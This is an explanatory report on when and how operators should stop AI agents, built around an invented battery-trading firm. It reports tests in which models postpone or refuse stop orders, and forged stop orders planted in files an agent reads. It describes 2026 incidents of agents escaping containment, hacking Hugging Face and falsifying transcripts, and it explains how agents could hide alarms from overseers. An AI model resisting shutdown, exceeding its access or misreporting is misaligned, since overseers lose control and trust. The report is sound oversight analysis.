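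REMIT, which covers wholesale power, also requires companies to test and monitor their algorithmic trading systems, but it does not specify which changes need a new test. The battery company would have to decide that itself, and could sensibly retest after any change that affects prices, quantities or payments.

Banks have broader guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from a faulty or misused model. Under supervisory statement SS1/23, in effect since May 2024, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks to have models validated independently, monitor their performance and review significant changes. US regulators replaced their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, in April 2026. The new version does not cover generative or agentic AI, so it gives US banks no specific instructions for an agent that rewrites its own memory. None of this guidance binds the battery company, but the company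 could still apply the principle of independent validation by giving the audit to someone who did not build the agent and does not earn a bonus from its trading.

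## Will an agent accept being shut down?

Most current AI agents stop when their operator tells them to, but not reliably enough for a kill switch to depend on their compliance. In tests published in October 2026, all seven models sometimes delayed stopping, refused to stop or kept working. Researchers have proposed several ways to make an agent more willing to stop, but each requires conditions that an agent trading in a fast market may not meet.

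### Why a stop can get in the way of a task

An agent can resist being shut down even if it has no wish to survive. Suppose the battery agent is scored on its trading profit, and an engineer plans to stop it at 17:00, before an evening sale that would earn €1,000 (the figures are invented). Plans that keep the agent running through the sale score €1,000 more, so a process that selects high-scoring plans will favour them, including one that keeps the agent running by leaving a worrying alarm out of its report to the engineer. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", and the same is true of almost any task.

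Elliott Thornley's *The shutdown problem* (2024) defines the goal as an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves that, under conditions that seem harmless, an agent will try to prevent the press if it prefers the outcome of staying on, and will try to cause it if it prefers the outcome of being off. One of these conditions is that the agent cares only about outcomes, not about whether it tampered with the button.

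*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that the theorem proves less than it seems to. An agent may have several goals, and respect for people's wishes could outweigh the gain from staying on. The theorem also describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop, and being asked could change what the agent does. A dog, for example, may drop food it found in the street when told to, even though it would prefer to eat it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) similarly argues that proofs covering most possible goals reveal little about the goals a particular agent has.

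Thorstad is arguing against the claim that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The objection has some force there, because people would be pleading with the agent to stop. It helps an operator less, because a routine order to stop trading doesn't obviously prevent a disaster, and an agent could conclude that the company would rather it finished the sale.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) shows when an agent would do better to let a person stop it. The agent's goal is to benefit the person, but it is unsure whether a certain action would. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or defer by proposing the action and letting the person decide.

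Say the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The expected values are:

- acting: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2
- switching off: 0
- deferring to a person who knows which it is: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is best because the person allows the action only if it is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, if the person is rational, deferring is never worse than the agent's other choices, and is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad. The result depends on the person's decision giving the agent information about whether the action is good. If the person pressed the switch at random, the agent would do at least as well by choosing for itself.

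People also make mistakes. Let e be the probability that the person decides wrongly, either blocking a good action or allowing a bad one. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e

This is better than switching off only when e is below 6/14, or about 0.43. Above that, the agent switches itself off, which is safe but useless. With the same payoffs, a more confident agent is a bigger problem, as the table shows.

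| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Deferring is best while e is below | Best choice above that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 − 14e | 0.43 | Switch off |
| 90% | 7 | 9 − 11e | 0.18 | Act without asking |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 0.02 | Act without asking |

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows different error rates for good and bad actions. If the person blocks a good action with probability f and lets a bad one through with probability m, deferring in the first example is worth 6 − 6f − 8m. If the person approves everything, f = 0 and m = 1, so deferring is worth −2, the same as having no overseer.

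Wängberg and colleagues give millisecond trading as a case where people can't process the data fast enough. An overseer who can only guess has an error rate of 0.5, so deferring is worth −1 and the agent does better by switching off. If a price is available for two seconds and the engineer needs a minute, even a correct approval comes too late to earn anything. So in this model, an agent in a fast market has no reason to submit individual trades to a person. The overseer's judgement is worth more on slower decisions, such as how much the agent may risk today or whether it should trade at all, and automatic limits have to cover the individual trades.

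### Criticism of the game's assumptions

The game assumes that the person knows everything the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, a person wants to delete some files and knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system. The agent knows only which system the deletion code was written for. All four combinations of operating system and code are equally likely.

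| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old system | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the person's best policy is to approve on the new system and refuse on the old one, which gives an average of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. If the agent runs code for the old system without asking and asks only about code for the new one, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. So even when the person is perfectly rational, an agent that serves her may do better by sometimes acting without asking her. A trading agent also has information its overseer lacks. Sharing all of it would remove the problem, but Garber and colleagues show that sharing only some more of it can make the agent defer less. They also note that the original result assumes asking has no cost, but waiting for an answer can lose money when prices move.

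Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that the agent in the game might not value learning, or might not be certain that deferring would teach it people's actual preferences. Ryan Carey found in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) that an agent can also refuse to stop because it starts with false beliefs about a person's values or competence. The game is based on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which an agent works out what a person wants by observing her.

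Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the game is limited to a single decision and makes the person the agent's only source of information about the goal. If there were another source, the agent might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide. Making the agent less certain of its goal has a drawback too, because an agent that is too unsure becomes ineffective. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reviews these weaknesses but also gives a more hopeful argument from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, that training could make deference stable by rewarding it directly.

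A more basic problem for the battery company is that the agent in the game tries to benefit the person. An agent trained to make trading profits has a different goal, so the theorem does not apply to it.

### How interruptions affect learning

Stopping an agent during training can teach it to avoid being stopped. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) looks for learning rules that prevent this in agents that learn by trial and error. An agent is safely interruptible if, in the long run, it learns the same behaviour it would have learned without interruptions.

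Suppose an agent in training can discharge the battery quickly and earn €100 at the end, or slowly and earn €80. An engineer uses a button to interrupt half of the quick discharges, which then earn nothing. An agent that learns from what actually happened values the quick discharge at 0.5 × €100 + 0.5 × €0 = €50, so it switches to the slow one. That may be harmless, but if the agent can also disable the engineer's button, it can do so and earn €100 again. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turns this into a small test game, with a square where the agent has a 50% chance of being interrupted and a button that prevents the interruption. An agent that seeks the highest reward presses that button.

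Whether interruptions cause this bias depends on the learning rule. Two standard rules, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each step, the rule moves that estimate toward a target. If r is the reward just received, s′ the new state and γ the weight on future rewards, the targets are:

- Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) among all possible next actions a′)
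- Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that actually comes next

When the engineer forces the next action to be a stop, Sarsa includes that stop in its estimate. Q-learning instead uses the best action the agent could have taken, so its estimate for the quick discharge stays at €100 (ignoring the weight γ) and the agent gains nothing by disabling the button. Sarsa and policy gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly according to the rewards that followed, both need modification to become safely interruptible, though a simple fix does not always work for policy gradient methods.

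Even Q-learning has this property only if the interruption replaces the agent's action and interruptions aren't so frequent that the agent never explores its other options. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several agents learning together. In its approach, the chance that an agent obeys an interruption rises only gradually toward 100%. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) points out that an agent collects less reward when someone ends a trial early. *AI Safety Gridworlds* notes that its test can stop working if the agent knows in advance whether an interruption is coming.

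These proofs provide only limited assurance about agents built on language models, because developers commonly train such models with policy gradient methods. A deployed agent can also learn about stops through its notes. If engineers stop the battery agent three times after it reports a high temperature, it might write "Temperature reports lead to lost trading time" and report high temperatures less often. An operator can reduce this risk by leaving interrupted periods out of the agent's performance score and checking its notes for lessons about stops.

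### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Thornley proposes training agents that have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent prefers earning €1,000 to earning €800 if both runs end at 17:00, but it has no preference between a run that ends at 17:00 and one that ends at 20:00. Its preferences are incomplete because it does not rank some pairs of outcomes at all.

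Having incomplete preferences differs from being indifferent. If the agent were exactly indifferent between the two runs, one extra euro would make it prefer the longer one. With incomplete preferences, it still has no preference between them after the euro is added, so a small gain from staying on gives it no reason to resist shutdown. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines incomplete preferences with a version of the off-switch game and requires that the agent's preferences about its task not depend on its preferences about shutdown.

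Thorstad reports that Cullen and colleagues have trained agents of this kind in simple grid games. The agents learned to choose short and long runs about equally often, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whichever they chose.

The main objection to agents that have no preference about how long they run is that they perform worse. Thorstad describes a game that lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses the button whenever the longer game offers more coins, while an agent with no preference about length presses it only about half the time. If the short game yields 1 coin and the long one 101, the ordinary agent gets 101 and the agent with no preference averages about 51. The loss has no upper limit, since the long game could offer any number of coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs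 from the ordinary meaning of the word.

How much this matters depends on what the agent is responsible for. If the battery agent had to renew its own server contract each month, it might let the contract lapse. But the company can renew the server itself, and should do so anyway to keep control of the agent. The drawback therefore seems acceptable when the operator decides how long the agent runs, provided the method works outside simple games.

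### Stop orders inserted into recorded work

In *ShutdownMod* (2026), Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues measured how seven models respond to an order to stop in the middle of a job. They took a recording of an agent at work, cut it off at a chosen point, added the order and asked the model for the next reply. The model could stop, postpone stopping, refuse, or first ask for confirmation that the order was genuine.

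The recordings came from two sets of test tasks, SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software projects) and Terminal-Bench 2 (jobs done by typing commands), and from SWE-chat, a collection of developers' real sessions with coding agents. Combining 50 recordings from each source with six kinds of order and ten cutting points gave 9,000 tests per model, or 63,000 across the seven models. The table shows the percentage of replies in which a model postponed the stop, refused it or tried to continue.

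| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

These figures make the models look somewhat more obedient than they were, because they exclude replies that neither stopped nor continued the work, such as empty or garbled ones. On Terminal-Bench, DeepSeek registered a stop in only 71.5% of its replies and Qwen in 73.9%. Fable 5 never resisted on that benchmark, but it still failed to register a stop 6.1% of the time.

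The reason given for the stop also affected the results. The next table shows the percentage of resistance for all seven models together.

| Order | Reason given | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct stop | None | 0.6 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Managerial intervention | A human overseer has requested an emergency halt | 0.6 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Production incident | A live system is down and needs the resources | 0.7 | 6.1 | 2.4 |
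| Scheduled shutdown | A scheduler has issued the signal | 1.0 | 6.4 | 1.2 |
| Task cancellation | The team no longer needs the work | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Budget warning | The agent has used 95% of its text allowance | 1.5 | 4.4 | 1.2 |

In all three settings, agents resisted least when their task was cancelled, perhaps because they had nothing left to finish. A budget warning could increase resistance. In one reply, Kimi treated the warning as a reason to apply its fix quickly, before the budget ran out.

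The timing of the shutdown order had no consistent effect. On SWE-bench, resistance rose from 0.3% in the first tenth of the recording to 1.2% in the last, and replies claiming that the work was nearly finished became more common. On Terminal-Bench, resistance peaked at 4.5% around the middle and fell to 1.9% at the end. Much of that fall came from Qwen, which resisted 21.6% of the earliest orders, often calling them suspicious, and 2.9% of the latest. On SWE-chat, the rate stayed between 1.2% and 1.5%.

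Models sometimes resisted a shutdown order even after confirming that it was genuine. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the resisting replies came after a successful check. Kimi, for example, confirmed a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because its finished repair was "unsubmitted". Some of this resistance was milder than it sounds, since in 18.5% of the SWE-chat replies with a known reason, the model agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing. In the other two settings, most resisting models continued with the task, so an operator who watches only for open refusals would miss most cases.

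A recorded setting can't show whether an agent would really shut down. The software blocked every command the models proposed, and replying "stop" doesn't prove that a live agent's processes would end. The models also couldn't prevent the order from arriving, so a model that would manipulate its operator into never giving the order would score as fully obedient. The tests covered only software work, with goals supplied by the task, and a trading agent with an open position might behave differently.

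Models may also behave better if they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues had two other AI models estimate the probability that each transcript came from a test. Their estimates averaged about 95% for SWE-bench and 98% for Terminal-Bench, but 79% for SWE-chat, close to the 81% they gave a set of real conversations. The SWE-chat results are therefore probably the better guide to ordinary use. Other experiments have found that some models resist shutdown, including the copying under threat of termination described earlier. Thorstad notes that clearer instructions have sometimes removed this resistance.

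### Genuine and forged stop orders

An agent that obeys every stop order is easy to sabotage. An attacker could send the battery agent an invoice containing the words "Emergency halt: cease all activity" shortly before it has to deliver 8 MWh. If the agent obeys and nobody takes over, the company pays the €2,400 shortfall charge from the earlier example. An agent that distrusts every such message avoids this but may also ignore a real stop order from its operator.

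Biyani and colleagues found this trade-off when they removed the means of checking. In a separate test, where stopping was the mistake, they planted a fake stop order from a human overseer in files and query results that the agent read, 32 times for each model. The table compares the results on Terminal-Bench. For genuine orders, it counts every reply that did not register a stop.

| Model | Did not stop on a genuine order, check available | Did not stop on a genuine order, no check | Stopped on a false order, no check |
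|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.2% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 5.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 6.1% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 26.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

Without a way to check whether an order was genuine, Gemini obeyed most false orders, while Qwen ignored all the false orders and nearly half of the genuine ones. The check made every model except DeepSeek more likely to obey a genuine order. There are no results for false orders with the check available, so its protection against forgery can only be inferred from how digital signatures work.

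The operator signs each order with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm the signature but can't produce one. In the tests, the agent received a short identifier for the operator's key before any order arrived, and separate software checked the signatures. Each signature covered the full text of the order, the task and the time of issue, so an attacker can't copy an order onto a different task, and the software can reject an order that is too old. The secret key has to stay outside any system the agent can read. An order to resume work also needs a signature, since a forged one could undo a genuine stop.

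If a check fails, the agent should report the message to its operator and carry on within its normal limits. An agent's doubts about an order should not affect the gateway, which confirms the operator's identity independently.

### Using cooperation without depending on it

A cooperative agent can make a shutdown much more orderly. It can finish its current step, cancel orders it no longer needs and list promises to suppliers that no other system records. For a planned shutdown, the company could send the agent a signed shutdown order with a ten-minute deadline and, until then, let the gateway accept only trades that reduce the agent's position. At the deadline, the gateway closes regardless of the agent's reply. In an emergency, the gateway closes first, and the agent can list its promises afterwards.

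Carey argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that a shutdown button should work even if the agent's goals or beliefs contain serious errors, because the button is a last resort for when something has gone wrong. He proposes a small, verified module that detects shutdown commands and can override the agent's actions. The agent should have no incentive to damage this module and a slight incentive to keep it. Operators can build the override now, using a gateway for money and an independent safety system for equipment. How to give the agent the right incentives is still a research problem, so the agent should also have no access to the module.

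Running many copies is another reason not to depend on consent. If each of the company's 40 copies independently ignores a stop order 1% of the time, the probability that at least one keeps running is 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33%. If their failures are correlated, as their trading errors probably are, that probability is lower, but many copies could ignore the order at once.

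## When should an operator stop an agent, and who decides?

An operator should stop an agent when the expected harm from letting it run is greater than the expected harm from stopping it needlessly. A fault can do far more harm than an unnecessary stop, so it is often right to stop an agent that is probably working properly. One person should be able to stop the agent, but at least two should have to agree to restart it.

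### Four ways to respond

An operator can slow an agent down, remove one of its permissions, pause it or terminate it. The table lists triggers for each response, with invented examples from the battery company.

| Response | Suitable triggers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Slight drift, or a few odd but harmless actions | Halve the largest order the agent may place |
| Remove one permission | A breached limit, or unexplained actions with one tool | Cancel the payment key after the agent splits an invoice to get under its limit |
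| Pause | Missing logs, no owner, or unexplained actions with several tools | Close the gateway and let a simple program make the evening delivery |
| Terminate | Costs above benefits, or drift that returns after a repair | Close the agent's accounts and hand over its duties |

Missing logs justify a pause even if nothing else seems wrong, because without them the operator can't tell whether any other trigger has occurred. An agent has lost its owner when the person responsible for it leaves and nobody takes over. It may keep working well for months, but nobody will answer its alarms.

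An operator weighing an agent's costs against its benefits has to include the cost of supervision. Suppose the battery agent earns €300 a day more than a simple bidding program would, but its model costs €120 a day and the staff time spent checking its work costs €250 a day. The company loses €70 a day by keeping it. There is no emergency, so the company can choose a quiet week to terminate it.

Removing a permission can backfire if the agent needs it to limit a loss. If the battery agent has already sold power, the reduce-only mode described earlier is safer than removing its permission to trade.

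ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies recommend rules that automatically cut an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. Unexpected behaviour can be hard to define, because each step may look harmless by itself. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI redesigned one set of safeguards to track where a whole session is heading, and to pause it if the model seems to be getting round an instruction or a safety boundary.

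### How likely must a fault be?

Let p be the probability that an agent is faulty, C the cost of a needless stop, and D the loss that stopping a faulty agent avoids, after deducting the cost of the stop itself. Stopping gains D with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p. It is worthwhile on average when

pD > (1 − p)C

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + D)

Suppose a needless stop costs the battery company €4,000 in lost trades and staff time, while stopping a faulty agent avoids €196,000 in damage and penalties (both figures are invented). The company should stop the agent if the probability of a fault is above 4,000 / (4,000 + 196,000), or 2%. It should therefore stop the agent even if it is 97% sure that nothing is wrong.

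A milder response has its own threshold. Suppose halving the agent's orders costs €500 if the agent is sound and avoids half the loss, €98,000, if it is faulty. Halving them is then worthwhile if the probability of a fault is above 500 / 98,500, or about 0.5%. Compared with halving, a full stop costs €3,500 more if the agent is sound and avoids a further €98,000 if it is faulty, so it is the better choice above 3,500 / 101,500, or about 3.4%. Between these two probabilities, the company should slow the agent down while it looks for the cause.

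### Why most alarms can be false and still justify a stop

The company rarely knows p directly but can estimate it from an alarm's record. Suppose a fault occurs on one day in 500, and the alarm catches 95% of faults but also sounds on 1% of days without one. The table shows what to expect over 10,000 days.

| | Fault | No fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 19 | 100 | 119 |
| No alarm | 1 | 9,880 | 9,881 |
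| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

Of the 119 alarms, 19 are real, so the chance of a fault when an alarm sounds is about 16%, eight times the 2% threshold. Stopping at every alarm would cost €400,000 in needless stops over the period and avoid about €3.7 million in losses.

A quick second check can prevent many of the needless stops. Suppose a second alarm is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent. The probability of a fault is about 95% if both alarms sound, but about 1% if only the first does, in which case the agent can continue. If the alarms use the same sensors or logs, their errors won't be independent, and a silent second alarm is less reassuring. The company can pause the agent during the check if a fault could do serious damage in that time.

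### Alarm fatigue and uncertain losses

People who hear many false alarms tend to stop taking alarms seriously. The alarm above sounds about four times a year with one battery and about 174 times a year with 40 sites, and roughly 146 of those 174 alarms are false. If tired staff dismiss half of the real alarms without looking, the share of faults that lead to a stop falls from 95% to 47.5%.

Alarm fatigue makes people less likely to follow the threshold for stopping an agent, but it doesn't change what that threshold should be. Even if the alarm works as designed, ten false alarms in a row will occur roughly one time in six, so such a run is poor evidence that the alarm is broken. A manager could tell staff the expected share of false alarms in advance and judge them on whether they followed the rule. Making the first response automatic and minimally disruptive also helps, because the response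 no longer depends on anyone's patience.

The rule also needs an estimate of D, which is often little better than a guess. Suppose D is equally likely to be €20,000 or €2 million, which give thresholds of about 17% and 0.2%. The company should average the two losses rather than the two thresholds. The average loss is €1.01 million, so the threshold is about 0.4%. A small chance of a very large loss therefore lowers the threshold a lot. If the loss could bankrupt the company, the threshold should be lower still, because the company might not survive to benefit from good results on average.

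D should also include harm to others. A company that counts only its own losses will stop the agent too late when most of the damage would fall on its suppliers or the public. Managers may also underestimate C by leaving out how a stop would affect customers who depend on the service.

A rough estimate is often good enough. In the example, faults would have to be about ten times rarer, at one day in 5,000, for the probability of a fault after an alarm to fall to 1.9%, just under the threshold. An operator can test its decision by asking how wrong each figure would have to be to change the decision.

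### Which stops must be automatic?

A stop has to be automatic if a fault can do unacceptable damage before a person can respond. At Knight Capital, positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million per second. At that rate, they would grow by about $3 billion in the time it took an engineer to wake up, log in and understand the problem, if that took 20 minutes.

| Signal at the battery company (invented) | Time before serious harm | What should happen |
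|---|---|---|
| A cabinet overheats | Seconds or minutes | The safety system disconnects it |
| The agent reaches its spending or position limit | Seconds | The bank or gateway blocks the action |
| Logs stop arriving | Minutes | The gateway pauses the agent, and an engineer investigates |
| The owner's staff account closes | Days | The gateway blocks large trades until a manager names a new owner |
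| The agent sells its reserve more often | Weeks | An auditor and the owner decide |
| Costs exceed benefits | Months | The owner decides |

Automatic stops, such as watchdog timers, work best with signals that ordinary software can measure, such as a temperature, a total or a missing file. They also need a safe state or a fallback controller, because there may be nobody present to deal with the consequences.

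A person should decide whether to stop an agent when the evidence needs interpretation or when stopping could do harm. An unusual purchase may be a fault or a sensible response to a broken cabinet. If a large delivery is five minutes away, an engineer may prefer to block new sales and let the delivery go ahead rather than stop the agent. A person should also decide whether to terminate an agent, because termination is harder to reverse than a pause.

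As ASD's ACSC and its partners advise, the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval, classifying them by their likely impact and by whether anyone can undo them.

### One person to stop, two to restart

Letting any one person stop an agent makes it more likely that somebody will. Suppose two engineers are on duty, and each would independently recognise a fault and act on it 90% of the time. The probability of a stop is 1 − 0.1², or 99%, if either can stop the agent alone, but only 0.9², or 81%, if both have to agree.

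When restarting an agent, the more dangerous mistake is approving one that is still faulty. If each of two engineers would wrongly approve such an agent 10% of the time, requiring both to approve reduces the chance of restarting it from 10% to 1%, provided they judge independently. They may make the same mistake if they read the same misleading dashboard, so at least one approver should examine the evidence separately and have no bonus that depends on the agent's trading.

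If any one engineer can stop the agent, someone could do so out of malice or nervousness, perhaps repeatedly. The operator can limit the harm by letting each engineer pause the agent but not terminate it, recording who ordered each pause, and reviewing it within a day. Punishing honest mistakes would discourage engineers from pausing the agent when they should, since most pauses that are reasonable when ordered will turn out to have been unnecessary.

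A slow restart can also discourage people from stopping the agent. If getting approval takes three days, a needless stop may cost €12,000 instead of €4,000, and the threshold for stopping rises from 2% to almost 6%. Operators should therefore have a quick way to restart the agent after a clear false alarm, with two approvers on call and a short list of checks. They should investigate for longer after a real fault.

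Before a restart, the approvers should know what caused the stop, whether the repair addresses that cause, and what other systems did during the pause. In an outage OpenAI described on its status page, a circuit breaker had paused part of the software that assigns computing power to models. Other software kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When the breaker was released, all the changes ran at once and took many model servers out of service. A paused trading agent could likewise return to a queue of orders based on yesterday's prices. The operator should clear the queue first, then restart the agent with low limits and raise them in steps.

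### Indefinite running or an expiry date?

An agent without an expiry date runs until someone decides to stop it, which may never happen if its owner has left or no one remembers why the company needs it. An agent with an expiry date loses its permission to act unless a named person renews that permission. Unlike a lease, which software renews every few minutes, an expiry date requires a person to decide every few months whether to keep the agent running.

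The best interval depends on the cost of each review. Let R be that cost, T the number of days between reviews, λ the daily probability that the agent loses its owner or stops being worth running, and L the loss for each day nobody notices. On average, such a change comes halfway between two reviews and goes unnoticed for T/2 days. The approximate cost per day is

R/T + λLT/2

The cost is lowest when the two terms are equal, which gives T = √(2R/(λL)). Suppose a review costs €1,000, the change happens about once in 1,000 days, and an unneeded agent loses €250 a day. The best interval is √8,000, or about 89 days, which costs about €22 a day. Yearly reviews would cost about €48 a day. Both figures assume that each review notices the problem, which won't be true if the owner renews from habit. A better test is whether the company would deploy this agent today, knowing what it now knows.

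The main drawback of an expiry date is that the agent may expire at a bad moment. To reduce this risk, the operator can send warnings beforehand, set different dates for different copies, and limit an expired agent to trades that reduce its position. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend expiry dates for credentials and for permissions that agents delegate to one another. The same reasoning applies to an agent that runs for months, though they don't propose an expiry date for the whole agent.

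### What the law and official guidance require

In joint guidance published in May 2026, ASD's ACSC and its partners ask organisations to name who owns the risk of an agent, who is legally accountable for it and who is responsible for errors. They also ask organisations to require a person's approval before an agent takes a high-impact action. The guidance is voluntary and does not specify who may restart an agent.

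The EU's AI Act makes human oversight mandatory, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output, and use a stop button or similar procedure to halt them in a safe state. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, to monitor the system, and to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If the organisation has reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the developer and the authorities.

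An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, which include safety components in electricity and water supply. For AI built into certain products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts, they apply from 2 August 2028. The battery agent would probably not count as high-risk if it only traded power and a separate system protected the equipment. The company would still benefit from following Article 26, since an overseer without the authority to stop the agent is of little use.

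### The Hugging Face incident, July 2026

OpenAI's record in 2026 shows how hard these decisions are. The agents were in training or under test, not working for a customer, but staff faced the same choices about alarms, stops and restarts.

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

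| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to agents using a shared service to exchange messages, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have gained control of that service. OpenAI takes it offline and revokes the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | The security tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
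| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives a new alert about its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were involved, informs Hugging Face and blocks the test |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version from the same model family |

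OpenAI identified its own agents nine days after the break-in began and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. By then the attack was over. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. The investigators don't know why so many ended then. They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

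The advice on 27 June looks wrong under the threshold rule. Pausing one test costs little. If it had cost $10,000 and could have avoided $1 million in harm (invented figures), a 1% chance of serious trouble would have been enough to justify the pause. The alarm was also specific, because staff had already traced the activity to agents using a service in ways nobody intended. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's report that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. But hindsight makes the decision look easier than it was, and OpenAI does not say how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless.

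The restart on 7 July may have been the more serious mistake. Responders had blocked the flaws they knew about, but the agents had been searching for any way around their restrictions and found another within a day or so. According to OpenAI, the leaders of the incident response did not yet understand why the message board mattered. Approval for a restart should therefore depend on both why the agents acted as they did and whether engineers have fixed the specific flaw.

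Staff had reported the shutdown complete by 23 July, but it had missed the version found on 29 July. An accurate registry might have shortened that search.

The evidence for this timeline has limits. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI tools to read more than a thousand long transcripts, and let OpenAI remove non-public information. Apart from that, METR says, OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions unless the report notes it. METR's review did not cover OpenAI's response, so the account of what staff knew and when comes from OpenAI alone. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, which is a reason to keep logs where agents can't alter them.

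### Later pauses and the conditions for restarting

After the incident, OpenAI changed its rules so that responders are expected to pause an activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to its August report. In June, the test had continued because staff were unsure. Responders may also end an experiment themselves, and OpenAI said it was working on software to terminate tests automatically if nobody answers. It also promised to settle who decides on pauses and who approves restarts.

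OpenAI also paused training. According to The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety*, it announced in August that it had stopped reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, on new models for two weeks. It had tested its research systems for weaknesses and expanded its monitoring. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold while it carried out smaller ones. This is a sensible way to restart, because any remaining fault would do less damage in a smaller run.

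On 20 September, another research model gained limited internet access from a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and disclosed the pause on 25 September, hours after reporting that its agents had acted beyond their instructions on US government websites during the summer. According to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026), OpenAI said it would resume only when confident that it had "additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again.

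Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* (2026). OpenAI had used teams of agents to try to break out of its research systems, repaired the weaknesses they found, and improved its monitoring and shutdown tools. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, also describes new offline environments for training. The conditions were more demanding than those of 7 July because OpenAI looked for unknown weaknesses as well as repairing known ones.

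OpenAI set the conditions for the restart and judged whether it had met them. The public learned about the restart three weeks after it happened. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood had found further weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told both organizations it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

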